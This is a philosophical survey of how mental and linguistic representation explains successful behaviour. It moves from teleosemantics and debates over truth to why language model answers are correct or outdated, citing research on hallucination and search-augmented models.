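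Shea (2024) applies the method to a more realistic case in *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, a reply to Christie, Brusse and colleagues, who had argued that the functions of biological traits seldom explain why the traits exist. He discusses a species of finch in which red-headed birds fight for nest holes and black-headed birds give way. He supposes that the birds have three inner states. R1 occurs when another finch of the species is present, R2 occurs when there is a nest site, and R3 makes a bird attack. R1 and R2 together produce R3 in red-headed birds but not in black-headed ones.

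To find the contents, we ask when attacking helped the red-headed birds' ancestors survive and reproduce. It helped when the nest site was good and the bird guarding it was the kind that gives way. So R2 represents that a good nest site is present, and R1 that a passive finch is present. R3 has directive content, meaning that it represents something to do, namely attack.

A numerical example shows how odd the content of R1 is. Suppose a bird gains 2 units from winning a nest and loses 6 from an injury. When two red-headed birds fight, each is equally likely to win the nest or be injured, so each loses 2 on average. When a red-headed bird meets a black-headed one, the red-headed bird gains 2 and the black-headed bird gets nothing. When two black-headed birds meet, each has an even chance of the nest and so gains 1 on average. If one-third of the population is red-headed, birds of both kinds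 average two-thirds of a unit per meeting, so the mixture is stable. A red-headed bird's R1 is then correct in two-thirds of its meetings. If a bird lost only 2.5 from an injury, the population would settle at four-fifths red-headed, and R1 would be mistaken four times out of five. It would still represent a passive finch, because only meetings with passive finches contributed to there being red-headed birds today.

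Christie, Brusse and colleagues point out that we need to take the harmful fights into account to explain why a third of the finches are red-headed rather than all of them. Shea agrees, but says that a theory of content has a narrower purpose. It only has to specify which outcomes were successes and what conditions made them possible, so it can leave out the occasions when attacking did harm. This is reasonable as long as nobody uses the contents to explain how common the trait is.

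### Why representation explains anything

Shea also asks why there are so many systems whose successes we can explain by what they represent. He answers that three features tend to occur together in nature: a system produces certain outcomes robustly, natural selection or another process has stabilized those outcomes, and the system produces them using inner states that bear exploitable relations to its surroundings.

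One reason for this pattern is that an organism that can get food in only one way will starve when something blocks that way, so selection tends to favor organisms that can get it in several. Learning also makes behavior more robust by giving an animal new ways to reach the same result and better judgment about when to use them. And one good way to achieve a result in changing circumstances is to act on inner states that track those circumstances.

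The features don't always occur together. For example, in many animals several backup mechanisms ensure that male traits develop together. Selection has made this outcome robust, but no part of the process has to represent anything. Shea claims only that the combination is common enough, and for good enough reasons, that when we recognize it we can expect other features too, such as ways of weighing different sources of information or of recognizing the same thing under different conditions. By contrast, knowing that something weighs less than 10 kg tells us almost nothing else about it.

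This gives Shea a reply to Egan's complaint that the idea of a mistake adds a standard that scientists don't need. For animals of design 1, being in state A with food on the left helps explain why animals with this wiring exist, while being in state A with food on the right doesn't. This difference doesn't depend on what interests the scientist. Egan could still describe it in terms of selection and correlation, without the word "mistake", but the scientist would need to distinguish the same two groups of trials, and for the same reason.

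### Usefulness and accuracy

Burge rejects the teleosemantic account of where broad content comes from. In *Origins of Objectivity* he argues that there is a "root mismatch" between failing to represent accurately and failing to perform a biological function. Biological functions concern survival and reproduction, which are practical matters, and "accuracy is not in itself a practical value". He accepts that perceptual states have biological functions, but he holds that the function of a state that detects predators, for example, is to start an escape, not to detect them.

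For example, suppose a rabbit hears 20 rustles in the grass and a fox causes one of them. The rabbit loses 1 unit of energy each time it runs away, and 100 if it stays put when there is a fox. If it runs every time, it loses 20 units, and if it never runs, it loses 100. Selection will therefore favor rabbits that run at every rustle, even though 19 of their 20 alarms are false.

Papineau thinks cases like this are no problem for teleosemantics. Each false alarm wastes energy, and the policy of running is useful only because there sometimes really is a fox. So the alarm still has the function of getting the rabbit away from foxes, and it performs this function only when it is true. Burge's own example avoids this reply, because he supposes that every alarm gives the animal exercise and makes it better at escaping later, so even a false alarm benefits it. Burge concludes that the false alarm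 misrepresents the animal's surroundings without failing in any biological function.

Graham answers in *The Function of Perception* that a trait can have more than one function. We use our tongues for both eating and talking, and the rabbit's alarm may have the functions of providing exercise and of representing danger. A false alarm provides exercise but fails to perform its representational function. Graham imagines a sperm-producing organ that becomes healthier every time it releases sperm. When no egg is fertilized, this benefit wouldn't show that the organ had performed all its functions.

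Graham also rejects Burge's general principle. Accuracy does nothing for survival by itself, but neither does being white. A polar bear's white fur helps it survive only because the bear hunts on snow, yet matching the snow is still a function of the fur. If a function had to be valuable in itself, the only functions would be things like eating, fleeing and mating. The heart wouldn't have the function of pumping blood, because pumping fluid isn't a benefit in itself.

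Vicente is more sympathetic to Burge and thinks camouflage is a poor comparison. A chameleon's skin hides the animal directly by matching its background, and selection favored the matching itself, whereas an accurate perception helps only through the behavior it causes. Vicente therefore agrees with Burge that selection acts on what perceptual states do, and that an inaccurate state can have beneficial effects. But he draws on Dretske to argue that accuracy is still a biological function. When selection favors a state that makes an animal flee, it does so because the state tends to occur when there is something to flee from. The state thereby acquires two functions, to cause fleeing and to indicate danger, and it can perform one without the other.

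Vicente adds that Burge's argument would prove too much. Burge thinks we can fully explain simple sensory states, such as an amoeba's response to light, by their biological functions and what they correlate with. But correlating with light doesn't by itself help an amoeba, just as accuracy doesn't by itself help a rabbit. So if the argument shows that accuracy isn't a biological function, it also shows that correlating with light isn't one.

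These replies weaken Burge's argument considerably, but Graham and Vicente both grant that a state can have either accuracy or usefulness without the other. So the fact that selection has favored an animal's states doesn't show that they are usually accurate. The rabbit's alarm, for example, is wrong 95% of the time. Psychologists have found that human vision is mostly accurate, which its usefulness doesn't guarantee, and they still need a theory like Marr's to explain that accuracy.

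A harder case for teleosemantics is an error that makes no practical difference. Suppose someone sees a hill 2.1 km away as 2 km away. Burge would say that the visual state is inaccurate, but this person will never do anything that depends on the exact distance. A teleosemanticist could reply that the same system estimates all distances, and that its method became established because it was useful for nearer objects. The content of the state would then come from a general rule, just as the content of a new bee dance does. Papineau's suggestion that the consumer of a visual state can be another part of the visual system may also help. A state that represents an edge may have the job of helping to build a representation of a whole object, and it can fail at this job even if the person does nothing.

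With these additions, a teleosemantic theory can allow for inaccuracy that does no practical harm. But it still holds that there would be no standard of accuracy if perception had never been useful, and Burge doesn't accept this. He thinks representing accurately is a function in its own right, which needs no explanation in terms of anything else. The dispute is more about where broad content comes from than whether it explains success, since both sides agree that accurate states help animals act successfully.

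### Behavior that neither succeeds nor fails

Shea's theory assumes that psychologists explain successes and failures. The philosopher Robert Rupert (2021), in a symposium on Shea's book, replies that cognitive scientists mainly look instead for behavior that departs from the null hypothesis, the assumption that two things are unrelated. If people read a page and then answered questions about it, the null hypothesis would predict no correlation between what was on the page and what they wrote. In fact the correlation is strong, and cognitive scientists try to find the mechanism behind it. A parent may be pleased or disappointed by a child's answers, but this is incidental to the science. Similarly, meteorologists don't set out to explain good and bad weather as such, even though hurricanes are bad and sunny days are good.

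Rupert gives several examples where it makes little sense to speak of success. People who have seen the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it are more likely to write "lamp" when asked to list furniture. Some people refuse to eat fudge shaped like feces even though they know it is fudge. Someone may throw a broken can opener across the room in frustration. Some people have the delusion that they are dead, and others have delusions of grandeur. Rupert expects psychologists to explain such behavior by what people's inner states represent, although nobody has succeeded or failed at a task.

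In his reply to the symposium, Shea accepts that cognitive scientists study all these things, but says that Rupert answers a different question. Rupert asks what kinds of behavior cognitive science explains, whereas Shea asks which kinds of behavior count as successes. He also thinks that some of the examples support him. People with delusions radically misrepresent the world, which is part of why their lives go badly, and explaining failure by misrepresentation is the counterpart of explaining success by correct representation. Shea puts the "lamp" example in another category, because the explanation there is that the vehicles, the two words, resemble each other, and their contents have little to do with it.

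Shea adds that calling something a success in his sense does not imply approval. Someone who catches a child falling from a climbing frame and someone who stabs a person in the heart may both succeed because they represented their surroundings correctly. This deals with the comparison with hurricanes, because meteorologists don't need the idea that a storm has failed at something, whether or not the storm is bad.

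The reply is less convincing for some of the other examples. If two patients have delusions, the fact that both misrepresent the world doesn't explain why one claims to be a king and the other claims to be dead. To explain this difference we have to say what each patient's states represent, and the explanation doesn't depend on the states being mistaken.

Shea could say that the states get their contents from other occasions, when they help people to do things successfully, and keep those contents when they occur in a delusion. Rupert anticipates this reply and doubts that it will work. Shea counts two inner states as the same type only if the system processes them in the same way, and the brain may process them quite differently during a delusion. This is a serious difficulty for extending Shea's theory to every state that psychologists study, although Shea doesn't claim that much for it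 and leaves beliefs and desires out of his book. It is less of a threat to the argument that broad content explains success, which requires only that psychologists explain some successes, such as a hand landing on a moving target or a bird finding the food it hid.

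## Whether truth can explain success

A chickadee that correctly represents where it hid a seed usually finds it. Someone can accept this link between correctness and success but still raise two objections to the claim that the correctness explains the success. The first is that theories like Millikan's define correctness in terms of success, which makes the explanation circular. The second is that words like "correct" and "true" only help us talk about many cases at once, and that something else explains each success. Philosophers usually discuss both objections in terms of truth, which is the correctness of a belief or statement. A belief's truth condition is how things have to be for the belief to be true, so stating it is one way to state the belief's content.

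### Circular explanations

In 1996 Godfrey-Smith objected to theories that define a state's truth condition as the condition under which acting on the state succeeds. On such a theory, saying that an animal succeeded because its state was true seems to say only that the condition for success held. A would-be doctor in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* gives a similar explanation when he says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", which just means the power to put people to sleep. Artiga's *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity* quotes Godfrey-Smith's requirement that a match between state and world be "conceptually distinct from the fact of success" if it is to explain success.

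One of Artiga's examples is a simple signaling system in fireflies. Females of the genus *Photinus* attract males by flashing in a particular rhythm. Females of another species, *Photuris versicolor*, copy the rhythm and eat the males that come.

Suppose *Photinus* males fly past 1,000 clumps of grass. Fifty clumps hide a female ready to mate, 20 hide a mimic, and only these 70 flash. Each flash puts a passing male into an inner state that makes him fly toward it, so 50 males mate and the mimics eat 20. On Millikan's theory, the state represents that a female ready to mate is there, because flying toward flashes produced offspring in the past only when one was there. If we say that one of the 50 males mated because his state was true, we seem to mean that he mated because the condition under which flying toward a flash leads to mating was met.

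Shea developed the objection in *Consumers need information* (2007). He allowed that such an explanation has a little substance, since it rules out the possibility that the male succeeded by sheer luck or through another animal's efforts. But it only places his flight in a pattern with earlier flights. It doesn't explain why acting on such states leads to offspring, except to say that "it just did in the past, and it does still".

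His remedy was to add an input condition. For a state to represent something, it must also carry correlational information about it, and its having carried that information must help explain why the system exists. A biologist could check the correlation by searching the grass, without finding out which males mated. They would find a female on 50 of the 70 occasions (71%) when a male is in the state, and on none of the other 930. A male that flew to clumps at random would find a female only 5% of the time. The correlation therefore helps explain why males that follow flashes do so much better than chance, and the explanation is not circular.

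Artiga replies that correlation is too common. The male's state also carries information about mimics, since a mimic is present on 29% of the occasions when the state occurs and never otherwise. A more serious problem is that the correlation is the same for the 20 males that die as for the 50 that mate, so it can't explain why one male mated and another didn't.

Artiga is right about single flights, but the correlation still explains how often flights succeed. If the number of mimics rose to 500, females would produce only 50 of 550 flashes, or 9%. Any male whose state was true would still mate, but the state would be mistaken 91% of the time instead of 29%. How often the state is true depends on how flashes correlate with females. The explanation of why a true state leads to mating is separate and much simpler: the male flies to the flash and the female is there.

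Millikan divided the matter similarly in her 2007 reply to Shea. She agrees that we need a kind of information to explain "what feeds simple representational systems", though she prefers her own account of it. According to Shea's (2008) review of one of her books, the correlations in her account usually hold only for a limited time and area, as the fireflies' would if mimics lived in one meadow and not in the next. But Millikan denies that we need information to explain why behavior succeeds when the representation behind it is true. In an earlier passage quoted in *The Role of Information in Evolutionary Biology*, she argued that the system using a sign settles what the sign represents, so any natural information it carries "drops out as entirely irrelevant".

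Shea's condition also has trouble with new signals. Suppose a bee performs a dance that no bee has performed before, and there is no nectar at the place it indicates. That dance has never correlated with nectar, so Artiga concludes that on Shea's account it has no content and can't be mistaken. Shea could answer by requiring a correlation between the whole range of dances and the whole range of places. The new dance would then be mistaken, just as a thermometer can be wrong at a temperature it has never registered.

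Artiga thinks Millikan's theory needs no such condition, because it defines content by past successes, while the success we want to explain is present. Elephants have tusks because tusks helped their ancestors, but today poachers kill elephants for the ivory. Similarly, a state's history settles its content before the male takes off, when he may still succeed or fail. Shea had already considered this reply and thought that pointing to the past didn't make the explanation of a present success any more substantial.

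We can avoid the circle by naming the condition. If "the culprit" means whoever broke a window, we learn nothing from being told that the culprit broke it, but we do learn something from being told that Tom broke it, even though Tom is the culprit. Likewise, it is informative to say that the male mated because a female ready to mate was in the grass. We can use Millikan's definition to find out which condition a state represents, and then cite that condition.

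*Representational Content and the Keys to Success* takes the opposite view to Godfrey-Smith and argues that content can explain success only if we define it in terms of success. The imaginary animals that turn right whenever they smell food on the left give one reason to think so. If correlation alone determined content, true representations would not lead these animals to success.

### Truth as the guarantee of success

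The firefly's state has one effect on its behavior, but a person's belief can lead to many actions, depending on what else the person believes and wants. *Success semantics* (Nanay 2012) traces one way of dealing with this to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. In 1927, Ramsey described a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. Avoiding these caterpillars is useful if and only if they are poisonous, since otherwise the chicken misses a meal. Ramsey suggested that we might therefore call the chicken's behavior a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous.

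The philosopher J. T. Whyte extended this idea to all beliefs in 1990, and the resulting theory is known as success semantics. Its formula is roughly as follows:

A belief's truth condition is the condition that guarantees that, whatever desire the belief combines with, the action they cause will fulfill the desire.

The formula works well for beliefs about means. Mellor and Bradley, in *Conditionals*, consider someone who believes that an action will get them what they want and that they will fail without it, and hold that the action succeeds if and only if these beliefs are true. But most beliefs aren't about means. Suppose Anna goes out for milk because she believes that the corner shop is open and that it has milk. If it is open but has sold out, her belief that it is open is true and she still comes home without milk. Requiring the person's other beliefs to be true as well would rule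 out such cases, but it would use truth to define truth.

Papineau's *Philosophical Naturalism* (1993) answers that we can work out the truth conditions of all Anna's beliefs together, like the unknowns in a set of equations. Suppose she has three beliefs, P, Q and R, and we don't yet know what they represent. P and Q send her to the shop when she wants milk, and the trip succeeds if the shop is open and has milk. P and R send her there when she wants stamps, and the trip succeeds if the shop is open and has stamps. Both trips depend on P and on the shop being open, so P's truth condition is that the shop is open. Q's is then that the shop has milk, and R's is that it has stamps. We couldn't have matched the conditions to the beliefs from the first trip alone.

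These equations assume that we know what Anna wants. Suppose we reinterpret all her thoughts about milk as thoughts about stamps, and vice versa. Her belief that asking at the counter will get her milk now counts as true only if asking gets her stamps, and her desire as satisfied only if she gets stamps. The desire is still satisfied whenever the belief is true, so Whyte's formula allows this absurd interpretation. Papineau rules it out by saying that a desire is for the result it has the biological function of producing. He rejects the simpler idea that a desire is for whatever makes it go away, because eating salted peanuts often makes people want more, and people who can't reach some grapes may stop wanting them.

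Anna can also fail because of an obstacle about which she has no beliefs. If the shop's door has jammed, all the beliefs behind her trip may be true and she still won't get any milk. Whyte replied that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way, and that this belief would be false when the door is jammed. Nanay objects that people don't need this belief to act. It is enough that they don't believe there is an obstacle, and they often try things they expect may fail. We could instead define the extra belief as whichever one would guarantee success if it were true, but then the formula would be true by definition and explain nothing.

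Nanay concludes that we should go back to Ramsey's more modest idea and apply it only to simple states that directly guide actions such as reaching. In *Still Unsuccessful*, González de Prado Salas (2018) argues that such revisions leave the theory's problems unsolved.

These are problems for a definition of truth, and they are much less serious for the claim that true beliefs explain success. Striking a match can explain why it lit, even though a damp match wouldn't have lit. Anna's true beliefs can likewise explain why she got milk without guaranteeing it. Circularity is a greater worry. Whyte defines a belief's truth condition by what would make actions succeed now, so he can't reply, as Millikan's defenders do, that the definition is only about the past. He would have to name the condition and say that Anna got milk because the shop was open and had milk in stock.

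### What "true" adds

If Anna got milk because the shop was open, it is hard to see what we add by saying that her belief was true. Deflationists about truth say that we add nothing. On their view, there is no more to truth than facts such as that the belief that the shop is open is true if and only if the shop is open. The British philosopher Paul Horwich holds that we have the word "true" because of "a certain logical need" (quoted in *Minimalist Truth*, 2022). For example, someone who doesn't know what Einstein's principle is can still endorse it by saying that it is true.

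*Deflating the Success-Truth Connection* (Wrenn 2021) traces a prominent objection to deflationism to Putnam, who argued in 1978 that deflationism can't account for how true beliefs explain successful action. People with true beliefs about how to get what they want generally get it, and the truth of those beliefs seems to explain why. Also in 1978, Hartry Field gave a different reason for assigning truth conditions to people's beliefs. He thought we don't need truth conditions to explain how beliefs and desires make people act, but we do need them to explain why people are reliable sources of information about the world.

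Horwich's answer to Putnam is to work through a case and see where truth comes in. In Horwich (1998), in *Truth*, the case is a man who wants a beer and thinks that he will get one by nodding. The same steps apply to Anna:

1. Anna wants milk, and she believes that if she goes to the shop she will get milk.
2. People who want something and believe that an action will get it normally take that action, so Anna goes to the shop.
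3. Her belief is true.
4. Her belief is true if and only if she will get milk if she goes to the shop.
5. So she will get milk if she goes to the shop.
6. She goes, so she gets milk.

Truth enters at step 3 and drops out by step 5. If we skip steps 3 and 4 and state step 5, a fact about the shop, we can still explain why Anna got milk. The original explanation was that her belief was true and that actions based on true beliefs tend to succeed. Horwich's is that she thought going to the shop would get her milk, and it did. In his view, "true" is useful here only because it lets us generalize. We can say that people with true beliefs about how to get what they want usually get it, instead of listing every case, such as Anna and the shop or the man and his beer.

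Some philosophers think that Horwich's list of separate explanations leaves out what the successful cases have in common. De Rizzo (2025), in *Deflationism, explanation and “because”*, points out that believing that a nod will get you a beer has little in common with believing that choosing a certain box will get you some money, but in the successful cases both beliefs are true. Papineau also thinks that we lose a general pattern if we stop mentioning truth, but he doesn't rest his case against deflationism on this, because arguments about the importance of explanatory patterns are "notoriously inconclusive".

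In a paper also called *Truth*, Gamester (2017) argues that a deflationist can't distinguish success that comes from being right from success by coincidence. De Rizzo describes Gamester's cases, which are set on an imaginary game show where the host hides a check for a million pounds in one of two boxes. Alison thinks the check is in box X, chooses X and wins. Callum also thinks it is in box X and chooses X, but somebody has secretly moved the check to box Y. A billionaire in the audience who loves box X is so pleased with his choice that she gives him a million pounds. On Horwich's pattern, both successes have the same explanation, although only Callum's was a coincidence. Each contestant thought that choosing X would bring a million pounds, chose X, and got a million pounds by doing so.

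But a deflationist can also mention what each of them believed about the check. Alison thought it was in box X, and it was, whereas Callum thought it was in box X, and it wasn't. This describes the difference without the word "true".

De Rizzo adds that truth can't be what separates coincidental success from other success. If the check had stayed in box X but Callum's million pounds had still been a gift from the billionaire, his belief about the check would have been true and his success would still have been a coincidence. The billionaire's gift makes it a coincidence, and a deflationist can mention the gift as easily as anyone else.

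De Rizzo proposes a compromise, which he calls Aristotelian deflationism. Following Aristotle, he says that a true belief is true because of how things are. Anna's belief that the shop was open was true because the shop was open, not the other way round. We can therefore say that she got milk because her belief was true, but the shop's being open explains why her belief was true, and so gives a more basic explanation of why she got milk. On this view truth does explain success, but we can always explain success without it. De Rizzo grants that strict deflationists may think even this gives truth too large a role.

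### Relying on what other people say

Field's point about reliability is harder for a deflationist to answer. Suppose Anna's neighbor Tom, who lives opposite the shop, has told her 40 times whether it was open and was right 38 times. He has also told her the time of the next bus 10 times and was right 5 times. Overall he was right 43 times out of 50, or 86%.

A deflationist can describe this record without mentioning truth by saying that when Tom thinks the shop is open, it usually is, and when he thinks a bus is due, it often isn't. These descriptions are more useful to Anna than the overall figure, and they have different explanations, since Tom can see the shop's lights from his window but his bus timetable is out of date. So "what Tom says is usually true" sums up his record without explaining it.

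But each of these descriptions pairs one of Tom's beliefs with a condition in the world. Suppose Anna knew his beliefs only as patterns of activity in his brain. She couldn't tell from the current pattern whether the shop was open unless she also knew which pattern went with its being open and which with its being shut. Tom's reliability is a reason to connect his beliefs with conditions in the world, even if truth is only a way of generalizing.

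Papineau makes a related point against deflationists who think that we don't need a theory of what gives beliefs their truth conditions. The rule that a sentence is true if and only if things are as it says helps only with sentences we already understand. If Tom says "Il negozio è aperto" and Anna knows no Italian, she can't apply the rule until she finds out that the sentence means that the shop is open, and a correct translation must have the same truth condition as the original. Likewise, if we know a belief only by its causes or its place in the brain, we still have to find out its truth condition. Papineau therefore accepts a modest view of truth, on which we need only a way of telling what each belief's truth condition is to understand truth, but he thinks we still need a substantial theory of how beliefs get their truth conditions.

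### Broad content without truth

Papineau's view leaves room for broad content, and he uses success to explain why it exists. Suppose Bill and Ben are physically identical and each thinks "Running around will make me warm". They both start running. But Bill succeeds only if running warms Bill, and Ben only if it warms Ben, so their beliefs have different truth conditions.

This argument doesn't require truth to be more than a way of generalizing. Horwich's explanation, that Anna thought the shop was open and it was, works only if the shop she had in mind is the one that was open. An individualist could still specify that shop by describing where she lives and which door she walks to. So a deflationary view of truth doesn't settle whether the individualist or the defender of broad content is right.

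Deflating content as well as truth, as Field later did in a 1994 paper, is more damaging. On this view, when Anna says that Tom believes the shop is open, she is matching his state with a sentence of her own, and the match doesn't depend on any deeper relation between his state and the shop. Broad content would then be too thin to explain anyone's success.

*Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* gives a different reason for doubt. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argues that deflationists can't explain systematic success, as opposed to a single success, and that we need causal links between words or thoughts and the things they refer to. The paper replies that the causal links that fix reference don't explain successful action. Whatever first connected Anna's word "milk" with milk, for instance, seems to have little to do with how she got a carton this morning.

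This is a good objection to explaining a success by the distant origins of a word, but it doesn't apply to relations that still hold when someone acts. Tom's beliefs about the shop still vary with its opening hours, which is why Anna can rely on him today. Even a deflationist about both truth and content can cite this correlation. Shea (2013), in *Naturalising Representational Content*, argues that a system acquires such relations as soon as we place it in an environment, whether or not anybody describes them, and that content is a real property if it consists of such relations. A deflationist could accept the relations and still deny that they amount to content, which is close to Egan's view of the frog and the fly.

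## Why a language model gave an answer and why the answer is correct

Tom is reliable about the shop because he can see its lights from his window, but the only outside influence on a language model while it computes an answer is the text it receives. Large models still answer a great many questions correctly. Burge, Peacocke and Shea developed their arguments mainly for animals and people, so applying them to language models takes some inference. Explaining why a model produced certain words is separate from explaining why those words are correct, just as explaining the rat's left turn was separate from explaining its meal.

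### From a question to a word

Suppose someone asks a model who the mayor of Westbrook is, where Westbrook is an imaginary town whose mayor is called Ruiz. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how the prompt, the text the model receives, leads to an answer. The program first replaces each token with a long list of numbers called an embedding. At this point, "mayor" would have the same embedding in any sentence. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in numbers from the earlier tokens, and a further step transforms the result. After many layers, the list for the last token depends on the whole question, and the model uses it to give every token in its vocabulary a score.

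To turn the scores into probabilities, the program raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Suppose "Ruiz" has a score of 5, "Lang" has 3, "The" has 2, and every other token has a negligible score. The powers are 148.4, 20.1 and 7.4, so the probabilities are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The program then takes the most likely token or picks one at random with these probabilities. Someone with the prompt, the weights and any random number used to pick the token could repeat every step without finding out who the mayor was.

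In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because a neural network has given her a credit score of 550. The bank shows her the network's ten layers of 128 neurons and lets her watch her data pass through them until "550" comes out, but she still can't see what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. With different training data, the same program might have rated her politics or her taste in films. Lucie wants to know what an output means. Why an output is correct is a different question, but the answer depends on what the output means, since "Ruiz" is the right answer only because it names Ruiz.

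### The same words, right in April and wrong in July

Suppose the model's developers finish training it in March and never change its weights again. In May the voters of Westbrook elect Lang, who takes office in June. Someone who asks the question in April gets the answer "Ruiz". Someone who types the same question in July gets "Ruiz" with the same probability, because the prompt and the weights are the same. Only the April answer is correct, and nothing inside the model accounts for the difference.

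A model's answer can also be worded differently and still be correct. In April the model might print "Ruiz", "Elena Ruiz is the mayor", or, in reply to a question in Italian, "La sindaca è Ruiz". Different prompts and internal activity lead to these different tokens, but all three answers are correct because Ruiz is the mayor and each answer names her.

Instructions for automatic graders illustrate both points. The grader in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* (2026) compares a model's answers with reference answers. In one worked example, it should accept "Tim Keller" when the reference is "Timothy M. Keller". In two others, a model names Donald Trump as the current US president. The grader should accept this answer when the reference is Donald J. Trump and reject it when the reference is Joe Biden.

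Several groups have measured how accuracy falls on facts that changed after training ended. In *RealFactBench* (2025), a test of fact-checking, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right about 70% of items from before 2024 and 49% of items from after 2025. The two periods had different items, so the newer ones may just have been harder.

A reform in Vietnam allows a better comparison. On July 1, 2025, the country went from 63 provinces to 34 and replaced its 10,035 communes and wards with 3,321 new ones. Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, used the official tables to write 7,995 questions about the new map, including questions about places that the reform left unchanged. For most questions whose answer had changed, they also recorded the answer that was right on June 30, so they could separate outdated answers from other mistakes. Seven small models whose answers showed no knowledge of the reform were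 right 32–35% of the time, and another 49–53% of their answers were outdated.

Other models could give the new provinces but usually didn't. When the question mentioned the reform, at least 20 of the 67 models Phan and Nguyen tested placed at least half of a set of old addresses in the right new province. When it didn't, 14 of those 20 gave the new province alone for at most 11% of the addresses. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did better, with 41 of 80. Putting a date in the question raised some models' scores to as much as 100%. The passing of time changes a frozen model's answer only if the prompt includes a date.

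A user might hope to spot outdated answers from a model's probabilities. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (Elbadry, Heakl et al., 2026) tested six models, whose training data ended between September 2022 and June 2024, on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs and owners. One model, asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, named Tuchel, a former coach, instead of Luis Enrique. The paper distinguishes outdated answers like this from invented ones, which name someone who never held the position.

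They then measured entropy, which is higher when a model spreads its probabilities over more tokens. The average was 1.12 for correct answers, 1.99 for outdated ones and 2.93 for invented ones. But 31% of the outdated answers had lower entropy than the median correct answer, so the models often seemed as confident in outdated answers as in correct ones. The year in a question can suggest that an answer may be outdated, and Elbadry and colleagues found traces of this in the models' internal activity. But if the prompt is the same before and after an election, the model's internal activity can't reflect the result.

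### How the world gets into the answer

The answer in April was correct because the election result had influenced the model's training. Voters had elected Ruiz, and reporters, officials and residents had written about it. The developers included some of this writing in the training text, or corpus. Training then adjusted the weights to make "Ruiz" more probable after words about Westbrook's mayor. When someone asks the question, those weights produce the answer.

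This chain supports the same kind of counterfactual as Anna's reach for the apple. If Lang had won the earlier election, the documents would have named Lang, training would have produced different weights, and the model would have printed "Lang". The answer therefore depends on who won, even though the model is connected with Westbrook only through text. People are often in the same position. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière argue that we too are connected with Aristotle only through writings and testimony, as Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*.

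The chain fails for anything that happens after the corpus ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses this failure to estimate when a model's training data end, based on the dates at which the model's accuracy changes on 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have answered reliably in advance. The chain can also fail earlier, when writers get the facts wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that large corpora contain many factual errors and that models reproduce them.

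Their main subject is a third kind of failure, in which a model produces a plausible falsehood that no document contained. They asked an openly available model to give Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if known. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

You can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so a model can learn it only from documents that state it. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements of birthdays, and 2,000 of them concern people whose birthday appears only once. If we collected more such statements, roughly one in five would concern somebody new. Kalai and colleagues trace this method of estimating how much a sample has missed to Alan Turing. A model that matches the statistics of its corpus will give dates for these new people too, and a random date is wrong 364 times out of 365, so the model will get about 20% of birthdays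 wrong. The errors needn't concern the people whose birthdays appear once, since the model may have memorized those, but the number of such people indicates how many others never appeared.

The exact result is a lower bound on the error rate. Let N be the number of training statements and s the fraction of them that concern facts seen only once. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

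The term δ measures, in a particular technical sense, how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the training data, and ordinary training tends to keep it small. With 100 million statements, s = 20% and δ = 0, the bound is about 18%. The proof assumes that the training text has no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way and that the facts follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues expect real error rates to be higher when the first two assumptions fail. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) points out that the bound is hard to check on a real corpus because δ depends on the true distribution of facts, which is often unknown.

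The result doesn't imply that models must invent everything. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier version of the argument by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, contrasts article titles with everyday posts about who did what, when and where. Perhaps half of such posts appear only once, whereas other authors cite the same articles repeatedly. The argument therefore gives no statistical reason for models to make up titles, although they have done so.

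Some errors don't come from the chain between the world and the model. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", one model answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. The prompt contained everything needed for the answer, but models receive text as tokens rather than letters, in this case something like "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K". A later model that spelled the word out step by step got the right answer.

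The birthday case also shows that a correct answer can be unreliable. A model that guesses a date at random will be right about once in 365 times. It computes the correct guess in the same way as the wrong ones, and no document connects that date with the person's birth. A well-known birthday, such as Einstein's, appears in many documents, and large models seldom get it wrong.

### When a model can search the web

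Many models can now search before they answer. The model prints a search query, and another program runs the search and adds the results to the prompt. In July, a search for Westbrook's mayor might turn up a report of Lang's victory, and the model would then print "Lang". Its weights are the same as in April, but its prompt is different. The tokens still have the same kind of explanation, but the election now affects the answer through a web page added to the prompt.

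In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of search on 144 questions whose answers keep changing. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the most accurate model in their main comparison, answered 48.6% correctly without search and 70.1% with it.

To find out what went wrong in the remaining cases, they tested the model first with only the pages that contained the answer, then with all of its search results. If it succeeded the first time and failed the second, the other pages had misled it. For GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, most failures occurred after the search had found the necessary information, and misleading pages were the main cause.

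In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues controlled what the extra pages contained. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini answered 70.8% of questions correctly when given only the pages with the answer. Adding outdated pages reduced this to 64.6%. Its score fell to 34.0% when the researchers also added irrelevant pages, fabricated pages and old pages with new dates, and removed the web addresses.

The models' answers depended heavily on the pages' dates and addresses. When the researchers swapped the dates of correct and outdated pages and changed nothing else, accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points. Swapping the addresses of correct and unreliable pages reduced it by 23.6 points. These cues usually accompany accurate information, but a model that relies on them will make mistakes when they don't. The animal makes the same kind of mistake when it follows a smell that a draft has carried to the wrong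 side.

### What counts as success for a model

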